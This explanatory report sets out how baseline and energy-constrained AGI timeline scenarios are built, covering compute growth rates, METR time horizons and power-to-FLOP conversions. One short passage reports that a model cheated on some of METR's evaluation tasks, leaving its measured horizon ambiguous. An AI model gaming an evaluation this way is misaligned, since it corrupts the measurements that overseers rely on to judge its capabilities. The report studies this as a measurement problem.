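# Baseline and energy-constrained scenarios for the arrival of AGI, and how their date ranges are made

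## What a timeline scenario is and what it is built from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when the first such system will exist. Over five years, expert forecasts shifted from mid-century toward the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

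Many of the dates depend on the amount of computing used for AI, which has grown exponentially for years. Forecasters therefore often work out two scenarios. In the baseline, computing keeps growing at its measured rate. In the energy-constrained scenario, the electricity supply for AI grows too slowly to sustain that rate, so computing falls below the baseline and AGI arrives later. The difference between the two dates is an estimate of how long a power shortage would delay AGI.

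### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has definitions that carry over fairly well to AGI timelines. Its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* describes a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and states that a scenario is not a forecast. A projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it the most likely one. Slightly narrower definitions work better for AGI timelines. A projection extends a measured trend forward, a scenario describes what follows if certain stated assumptions hold, and a forecast attaches a probability.

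The same calculation can serve as a projection, a scenario or a forecast. METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are, measures the length of software task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes a deliberately naive extrapolation from 39 minutes for OpenAI's model o1, with a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching tasks of one working month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. This is a projection. It becomes a scenario with the added premises that computing keeps growing as before and that AI does not speed up research. It becomes a forecast only when somebody assigns it a probability. METR's researchers had reasons to expect a different date, because they thought that limits on computing would slow the growth somewhat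 and that automated research would later speed it up.

The word "baseline" means different things in a projection, a scenario and a forecast. In a projection, it is the current trend continued unchanged. In a scenario, it is a reference case that deliberately leaves out the factor under study. The IPCC (2014) describes its own baselines, which leave out new climate policy, as "counterfactual constructions" rather than predictions. Baselines for AGI timelines leave out any new physical limit. In a forecast, readers easily take "baseline" to mean the central estimate. This causes confusion because someone who expects power to run short considers the unchanged trend the less likely path.

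The meaning of "energy-constrained" shifts in the same way. In a projection, it means a lower growth rate from some year on. In a scenario, it means an assumption about electricity supply. A forecaster has to judge separately how likely the shortage is and how long a delay it would cause. Authors sometimes mix these uses up. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that some studies call their best guess a scenario.

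In the Base Case of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI*, data centres' electricity use rises from about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh; one is a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024 to around 945 in 2030. In the Lift-Off Case it passes 1,700 TWh in 2035, and in the Headwinds Case it levels off at around 700. The Base Case already allows for supply constraints, so it is not a baseline in the sense above. Nor is the Headwinds Case purely an energy-constrained scenario, because the IEA attributes it mainly to slow adoption of AI, with local bottlenecks and tight supply chains as further causes. Data centres could use the same amount of electricity whether demand for computing is low or power is too scarce to meet that demand, but only the second situation is energy-constrained. The IEA assigned no probabilities to these cases. A year later, in *The AI and energy nexus continues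 to evolve rapidly*, it did make a forecast when it judged that bottlenecks had made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

General AI scenarios do not isolate electricity either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ranging from stalled to accelerating progress. In the scenario where progress slows, energy is one of several bottlenecks, alongside hardware, infrastructure, natural resources and data. A modeller has to deliberately build a strict energy-constrained scenario, in which electricity is short and everything else matches the baseline.

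### From electricity to a date

A timeline scenario starts from electricity, chips and money, which together determine physical compute, the amount of arithmetic that machines can carry out. Effective compute also includes the gains from better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. More effective compute yields more capable systems. The modeller counts some level of capability as AGI, and the scenario's date is the year in which its projected path crosses that level.

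Builders of data centres state their size in gigawatts (billions of watts). A gigawatt measures the rate of electricity use, like the speed of a car, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount, like the distance driven. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* equates 100 megawatts with the yearly consumption of 100,000 households, so a gigawatt would match that of about a million. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 TWh. According to the IEA, servers account for around 60 percent of the electricity used in a modern data centre on average, and cooling for about 7 percent at efficient sites and over 30 percent at inefficient ones. A data centre can be running within two to three years, but the energy system around it has longer lead times (the time from the decision to build something to its use).

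The binding constraint is whichever of electricity, chips and money runs short first, and it sets the pace. Modellers can start their calculations from any of the three. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) started from money in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimated OpenAI's spending on research computing and converted that into a number of operations, using what they call guesswork about which chips the company used, at what prices, and how fully.

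The unit for those operations is the FLOP, one piece of arithmetic on real numbers, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, regardless of how fast they are done. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second without stopping, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 400 million years.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. A developer with four times the physical compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate than physical compute. Bengio and colleagues cite studies of language models that put the gain at about threefold a year but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, that range compounds to a gain of between 8 and 216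 times.

The next step is to convert effective compute into capability. Whitfill and colleagues write this as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier and Y is METR's measure, the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a system completes correctly half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take rather than by the machine's running time. It is much shorter if the required success rate is higher. For the best systems of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give 2.5 hours at 50 percent success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80 percent.

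Other modellers choose another output. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) it is f, the fraction of tasks that AI can automate:

f = σ( v · (log(CS) − log E) )

Here C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, E is a fixed amount of effective compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When CS equals E, the bracket is zero and AI can automate half the tasks. The curve is steeper when v is larger. With the standard logistic curve and natural logarithms, going from half of the tasks to 99 percent takes 99 times as much effective compute if v is 1, but only about ten times as much if v is 2. The date for 99 percent therefore depends heavily on v.

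The last step needs a threshold, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, again bases on time horizons in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group extends METR's trend, guesses how long a horizon the milestone would require, and derives the corresponding level of effective compute.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose physical compute quadruples every year, algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and reaches the threshold after 2.8 years. If a power shortage slows the growth of physical compute to a doubling each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches the threshold after 3.9 years, a delay of just over one year. If AGI instead needs a million times today's effective compute, the same shortage causes a delay of a little over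 two years. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes the delay uncertain too.

This arithmetic probably understates the effect of a computing shortage, because it assumes the shortage doesn't affect efficiency gains. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need computing, so a shortage can limit A as well as C. However, AI systems that take over research work could raise A without any extra electricity. The AI Futures Project lists energy, chip production, investment and recruiting among the limits that could slow the trend, and automated research among the things that could speed it up.

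### What counts as arrival

A forecast year for AGI means little without a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it economically, as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. If physical work such as plumbing counts, robots have to be ready as well. Even in the fastest of the OECD's scenarios, AI matches people at cognitive work by 2030 but still largely lags behind them at physical tasks.

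High-level machine intelligence is a common target in surveys of experts, but its definition varies. Sarma and colleagues define it in one chapter as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task. AI could meet the first definition years before the second. The RAND team drafted its text largely with language models and lists inconsistent terminology among the faults it had to correct, but this inconsistency remains. Wording also matters in the surveys themselves. The review cites one from 2023 with a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

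The AI Futures Project uses a much narrower milestone, the automated coder. In the December 2025 model, this is an AI that replaces the entire coding staff of an AGI company. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later definition is easier to meet, since a company could prefer the AI to its engineers even if they could still do things the AI could not. Neither definition requires any skill at law, medicine or management. The group's top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) does, because it must be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group says its model's translation from research ability to general ability is very rough, so a TED-AI date involves more guesswork than an automated-coder date.

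METR's researchers think AGI has an "infinite" time horizon, meaning that it can complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so anyone who extends METR's trend to AGI must either accept some finite horizon as good enough or assume that growth becomes faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project favours faster-than-exponential growth for this reason.

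### The first system and the many copies

Even with the definition fixed, "AGI in 2032" can refer to three different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

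The gaps between these events have varied widely. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years before wide use.

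Electricity matters differently at each stage. Creating the first AGI takes one training run and the experiments that lead up to it. Bengio and colleagues report that, at current growth rates, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The IEA's central projection is that all the world's data centres will use 950 TWh that year, an average of about 108 gigawatts. The largest run would use 4 to 15 percent of that power while it lasted, and a company with enough money might well secure that much even if the rest of the industry did not have enough.

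Every copy of a deployed AGI needs power to run. By the IEA's estimate, answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take little electricity, less than 4 TWh a year. But video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which the system works through many steps by itself) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query. At a thousand times, the same number of requests would need up to 4,000 TWh a year, about four times the IEA's projection for all data centres in 2030. The real figure could be far lower, because most searches will never become agentic tasks and the IEA also finds that energy per AI task has lately been falling at least tenfold a year. Still, a company could have AGI running in one building before there was enough power to use it in every office. The shortage would delay deployment, and therefore AGI's effect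 on society, without changing the date when AGI first existed.

A power shortage that limits how many copies of a system can run can also delay the first system. The IEA notes that the pace of data-centre building depends on the returns investors expect, and a developer that cannot power enough copies to sell has less revenue to show investors when it seeks money for the next training run. If the shortage also reduces the computing available for researchers' experiments, then in the model of Whitfill and colleagues algorithms improve more slowly, and the first system comes later.

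## The baseline: extending measured growth rates

A forecaster builds a baseline by taking a quantity that has grown exponentially, drawing a straight line through its logarithm, and extending the line into the future. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios take up equal distances, so a quantity that doubles every year rises by the same amount every year. The line has the form

log y = a + b·t

where y is the quantity, t is the date in years and b is the slope. With natural logarithms, the quantity multiplies by e^b each year and doubles every (ln 2)/b years. A slope of 0.92, for example, means growth of 2.5 times a year, or one doubling every nine months. Small differences in slope add up quickly. Growth of four times a year gives a factor of about 1,000 over five years, while growth of five times a year gives more than 3,000.

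Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the computing behind AI, recommends this method. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, advises assuming that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it should not. Epoch expects the growth to be exponential because technology and investment often grow in proportion to their current level. It does not claim that the method can date AGI, because existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI and nobody knows how much more computing AGI would take. The modeller has to take the threshold for AGI from another source.

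### How fast computing is growing

Several measures of computing have grown roughly exponentially, but at quite different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months | since 2010 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4 times | 6 months | 2024–2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months | since August 2024 |
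| Performance of the largest AI clusters | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| New AI chip capacity sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Power of the largest AI clusters | 2 times | 12 months | 2019–2025 |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4 times | 25 months | since 2020 |

A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work on one job. Training compute has grown faster than the performance of the largest clusters, partly because developers have lengthened their training runs. Cluster performance has grown 2.5 times a year and run length 1.4 times, which together give growth of 3.5 times a year. The rest of the gap probably comes from runs that occupy more of a cluster or use its chips more fully, though some of it may only reflect the different periods over which the growth rates were measured. The power of the clusters has grown more slowly than their performance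 because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

The figure for new chips excludes 2023, when quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. This surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was led by Nvidia's H100 chip. Including 2023 would make the average much higher than the rate since. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

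A single training run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for some years because it uses only a small share of them. *AI in 2030* puts that share at about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while the run is under way. The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. If they started with a quarter of the total and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's grew 2.5 times, they would be using all of it in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

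A scenario for the first AGI should therefore start from training compute, because its threshold is usually an amount of effective compute for one system. The growth rate should fall towards that of chip capacity as the leading developers become less able to enlarge their share of chips. A scenario for how widely people can use AGI should start from the installed stock of chips. Even that may understate the growth in useful work, since Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Cluster size is the natural starting point for questions about electricity. The energy-constrained path has to use the same series as the baseline, because otherwise part of the difference between the two dates comes from the change of series.

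### METR's time horizon and the choice of window

A baseline can be made by extending METR's time horizon, a measure of capability, without modelling compute. This baseline has no term for power, so the modeller needs a separate link from compute to capability before adding a power shortage.

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of success against the logarithm of task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The main fit gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR's researchers trust the slope more than any one model's horizon,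 because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together.

The estimated doubling time still changed for recent models when the tasks changed. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, making the trend steeper. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. A forecaster using this one dataset can therefore choose a doubling time of about six and a half months, a little over four, or just under three, depending on the starting year.

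In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. The correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, from about 14.5 hours to 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a corrected doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. The 89-day figure predates the correction.

The choice of window makes a large difference even for a fairly close target. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the target is one working month, or 167 hours, which is a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. The first model METR measured at about this level was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026. Counting from then, a horizon that doubles every 89 days would reach one month after about 10 months, in early 2027. Doubling every four months would take 13.5 months, until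 late spring 2027, and doubling every seven months, the traditional long-run figure, would take 24 months, until spring 2028.

A long window contains more models, so chance affects the trend less, but a short window is better if the pace really has changed. METR's researchers originally had little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

Results so far have favoured the shorter windows. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast from that January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she had expected for the year had already happened.

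There is a reasonable argument that the pace will fall back. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computing. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as total computing spending. The post put the expected slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

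The scale might also exaggerate recent growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a large one. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and o1's was 39 minutes at the end of 2024, so a trend line that starts in 2023 includes this easier range and may be too steep.

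But growth has stayed fast for horizons above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every three to four months. Two models are limited evidence, and the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours. Still, both horizons are above 30 minutes, so the easy stretch below that length can't explain the year's pace. For a baseline that runs a year or two ahead, four months seems the most defensible doubling time. A longer projection should also show the result for a seven-month doubling time.

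### Measurements above 16 hours

The example starts at 16 hours because METR's measurements become unreliable there. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning about this since May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR estimates Mythos Preview's horizon at 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 17 months to reach one month from the bottom of that interval and 6 months from the top. Uncertainty about the starting point therefore matters almost as much as the choice of window.

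Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure would put the model past the one-month mark already, but METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

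Requiring a higher success rate pushes the date later. At 80 percent, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is about 3.1 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon from there takes 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at one doubling every four months, compared with 13.5 months at the 50 percent standard.

METR has since updated its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. An exponential trend on tasks that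 a computer can score is therefore weak evidence about the parts of research that it cannot score.

Data from inside companies suggest shorter horizons. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. It finds that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of under three hours rather than 16 hours.

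The same figures give less support to the claim of slow growth. In October the agents succeeded 35 percent of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23 percent in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is faster than METR's long-run trend, although it may be slower than a doubling every four months, and the mix of tasks could have changed. A forecaster who thinks OpenAI's tasks are the better guide to real work should probably lower the starting point before lowering the growth rate. Starting from three hours, with a doubling every four months, the one-month horizon is 23 months away.

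### Growth that is faster than exponential

Some forecasters replace the straight line with one that bends upwards, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, then n doublings take

d · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

months. With a first doubling of four months and a shortening of 10 percent each time, the horizon goes from 16 hours to one month in 12 months instead of 13.5. Reaching ten working years takes 26 months instead of 41. An infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months. The shape of the curve hardly affects nearby targets, but it dominates the date for distant ones.

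METR's researchers consider such a curve on conceptual grounds, because it can reach the infinite time horizon they ascribe to AGI. They also think training models for independent work is likely to speed up the trend.

The measurements do not settle whether growth is exponential or faster. METR fitted both an exponential and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to data from models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Doubling times have become shorter since then, as a faster-than-exponential curve would predict. But a one-time speedup around 2024, which the spread of reinforcement learning could have caused, would look much the same.

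Recent evidence from Anthropic raises the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that benchmark scores for the company's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. This is better evidence for faster-than-exponential growth than a bend in a chart, because it identifies a cause that could persist. But outsiders cannot easily check it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One increase in the growth rate also does not show that the rate will keep increasing.

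A forecaster could equally well expect the curve to flatten. METR does not fit a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also notes that fitting only the early part of such a curve can give very different ceilings from nearly identical data. The absence of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence of where a ceiling might be.

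### What has to keep growing

Extending the trend in training compute assumes that everything it depends on, including money, will keep pace. *AI in 2030* projects that the cluster for the largest training run of 2030 would cost around 200 billion dollars, close to 1 percent of current US GDP. To justify such spending, AI companies' revenues would have to keep tripling every year. So far the leading companies have been able to pay for the growth. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 433 million in all of 2023.

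The baseline also depends on training data and on electricity arriving as fast as developers can install chips. The datasets for general-purpose models have been growing 2.7 times a year, and high-quality human-written text is becoming scarce. Epoch expects images, video and AI-generated text to fill the gap, and argues that reasoning training needs much less new human data. If that is wrong, developers could have all the chips and power in the baseline but get less capability from them.

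Training runs cannot keep getting longer, even if money, power and data remain plentiful. Once a developer starts a run, it is largely committed to the methods and chips of that moment, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones. If a model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run of T years must begin T years earlier. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. This makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty about these rates, Epoch puts the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

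In a dataset of 38 models, the length of frontier training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. On that trend, runs reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaces the contribution of longer runs, growth in training compute then falls from 4–5 times a year to 2.9–3.6 times. The drop could be larger, because Epoch attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to training time, and losing a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale would leave 2.5–2.9 times a year. An increase in training compute that takes three years at 4.5 times a year would take ten months longer at 3.2 times. A baseline that extends the old growth rate past 2027 leaves out this delay.

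Developers can avoid the delay by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. But the baseline would then require more power, because additional chips all draw power at once, whereas a longer run uses more energy in total without drawing more power at any moment. To keep training compute on its previous trend, developers would have to increase the computing power of their clusters 1.4 times faster every year than before. Unless chip efficiency also improves faster, growth in power demand would speed up by the same factor.

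## Turning a limit on electricity into a limit on computing

An energy-constrained scenario needs a rule for converting watts into training compute. The rule follows from the units:

C = P · η · u · T

C is training compute in FLOP, and P is the power that the cluster and its cooling draw, in watts (joules per second). η (eta) is the number of operations the hardware can do per joule at full speed. Utilisation, u, is the share of full speed the chips reach in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

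Meta, for example, trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth. Epoch AI therefore counts 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts for the cluster. An H100 does up to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which at that power is about 590 billion per joule. At full speed for 72 days, the cluster would have done 10²⁶ operations. The training run took 3.8 × 10²⁵, so utilisation was about 38 percent.

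### What each factor contributes

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, gives an example close to the historical averages. If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs become 26 percent longer and chips do 40 percent more operations per joule, power has to grow by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for 59 percent of the growth in compute, better chips for 24 percent and longer runs for 17 percent.

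Utilisation adds almost nothing to growth. Large runs typically reach 30 to 40 percent utilisation, and EPRI found no clear trend. Even perfect utilisation would give only a one-time gain of about 2.5 times.

In a baseline, the modeller fixes compute and uses the formula to solve for power, so more efficient chips reduce the electricity that AI needs. When the modeller instead fixes power and solves for compute, as in an energy-constrained scenario, more efficient chips increase the computing that AI gets. EPRI acknowledges, as a weakness of its own method, that a breakthrough in efficiency could speed up computing instead of slowing the growth in power demand, especially where power is scarce.

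Training compute would keep growing even if the power supply stopped growing. EPRI expects efficiency to improve by 33 to 52 percent a year and training runs to lengthen by 10 to 20 percent a year. Together, these would multiply training compute by 1.5 to 1.8 each year. Over five years it would grow by a factor of 7 to 20, compared with about 1,000 if it quadrupled every year.

### How much power the baseline needs in 2030

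In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch expected three changes to reduce the power this requires:

- Chips would do about 4 times as many operations per joule, if efficiency kept improving by 28 percent a year.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the operations per joule.
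- Runs would last 3 times as long, if they kept lengthening by 20 percent a year.

Together these gains come to a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a little over 200, so the run would need about 200 times the power of the Llama cluster, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

The result depends heavily on each gain. If runs stayed at 72 days, the power needed would be 17 gigawatts. If the switch to 8-bit numbers saved nothing, it would be 11 gigawatts. If chips improved by 40 percent a year instead of 28, it would be only 3 gigawatts. The assumed tripling of run length, from 72 days to about seven months, is compatible with the limit on run length in the previous section.

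### How much power one developer could get

Six gigawatts is only about half a percent of American generating capacity, but getting that much to one developer is difficult. Epoch expected the largest single campuses to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts. Epoch found only two American power plants above 3 gigawatts built since 2000.

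A developer can get around the limit at one site by spreading a run over several. Each site processes its own part of the training data, and the sites exchange updates after every batch. Google has already trained Gemini models this way. Epoch judged that the connections between sites would be a smaller obstacle than the power, so its main calculation covers the whole country:

1. American data centres drew a little over 20 gigawatts on average. They typically use 40 to 60 percent of their capacity, which puts total capacity at about 40 gigawatts.
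2. At 15 percent growth a year, capacity reaches 90 gigawatts by 2030.
3. Uses other than AI, such as cloud computing and internet services, grow by 8 percent a year and take 60 gigawatts.
4. This leaves 30 gigawatts for AI, ten times the 3 gigawatts it had at the end of 2023.
5. The developer with the most power gets 33 percent of that and devotes 80 percent of its share to one run. Together these make 26 percent, or about 8 gigawatts.

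The 33 percent is Epoch's estimate of Google's share of the AI chips in use at the start of 2024. The 80 percent comes from assuming that a developer uses as much computing to run last year's models as it used to train them. If training compute grows fourfold each year, the developer then uses four units to train new models for every one it uses to run old ones, so training takes 80 percent of the total.

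In this central case, the 8 gigawatts available exceed the 6 gigawatts needed, so electricity doesn't hold back the baseline before 2030. But in this calculation, capacity for AI grows by 47 percent a year, while the power needed for the largest run grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If both rates continued, then about half a year later the largest run would need more power than its developer could get.

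### How uncertain inputs widen the range

Epoch gives an 80 percent interval of 2 to 45 gigawatts for the largest distributed run. The interval is wide partly because AI gets whatever power is left after other uses. If total capacity grew by 10 percent a year instead of 15, it would reach 71 gigawatts, leaving 11 for AI, of which the largest run would get about 3. If it grew by 30 percent, it would reach 193 gigawatts, leaving 133 for AI and about 35 of that for the largest run. Epoch also considers anything from 16 to 40 percent plausible for the developer's share, and that range alone moves the central result between 5 and 12 gigawatts.

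To combine these uncertainties, Epoch gave each input a low, middle and high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and fitted a probability distribution to them. It then drew many combinations of inputs and calculated the largest possible run for each. With runs of two to nine months, the results span 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The highest power estimate is about 22 times the lowest, and uncertainty about duration and efficiency widens the range to a factor of 100 in compute. At fourfold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years. If the low end is right, the baseline reaches the power limit about 20 months before it would have reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

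Epoch also assumes that some inputs are correlated. For example, it expects power capacity and chip production to grow fast or slowly together, because whoever invests heavily in chips will also invest in power. It gives run length and power growth a positive correlation too, reasoning that developers will train for longer if power is short. That reasoning seems to call for a negative correlation, since it pairs long runs with slow power growth. A negative correlation would narrow the range, because longer runs would partly make up for a power shortage.

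### Later projections

A year later, EPRI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, a range that Bengio and colleagues also report. EPRI divided the growth in training compute, 3.6 to 4.9 times a year, by its growth rates for efficiency and duration. This gave growth in the largest run's power of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a median of 2.6. Most of that range is above the historical rate of 2.2, because EPRI expects runs to lengthen more slowly and developers to compensate with larger clusters. If developers accept slower growth in compute instead, power demand will be lower.

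The projection also depends on its starting point. EPRI's trend line passes through about 80 megawatts at the beginning of 2025, but the cluster that trained xAI's Grok 3 around that time had a capacity of 150 megawatts. Starting from 150 megawatts, the same growth rates give 8 to 31 gigawatts after five years.

EPRI's range of 4 to 16 gigawatts estimates how much power developers will want, and Epoch AI notes that suppliers may not be able to deliver it, especially at the upper end. Epoch's earlier range of 2 to 45 gigawatts estimates how much power a developer could get. An energy-constrained scenario needs both figures, because the constraint begins when the power wanted exceeds the power available.

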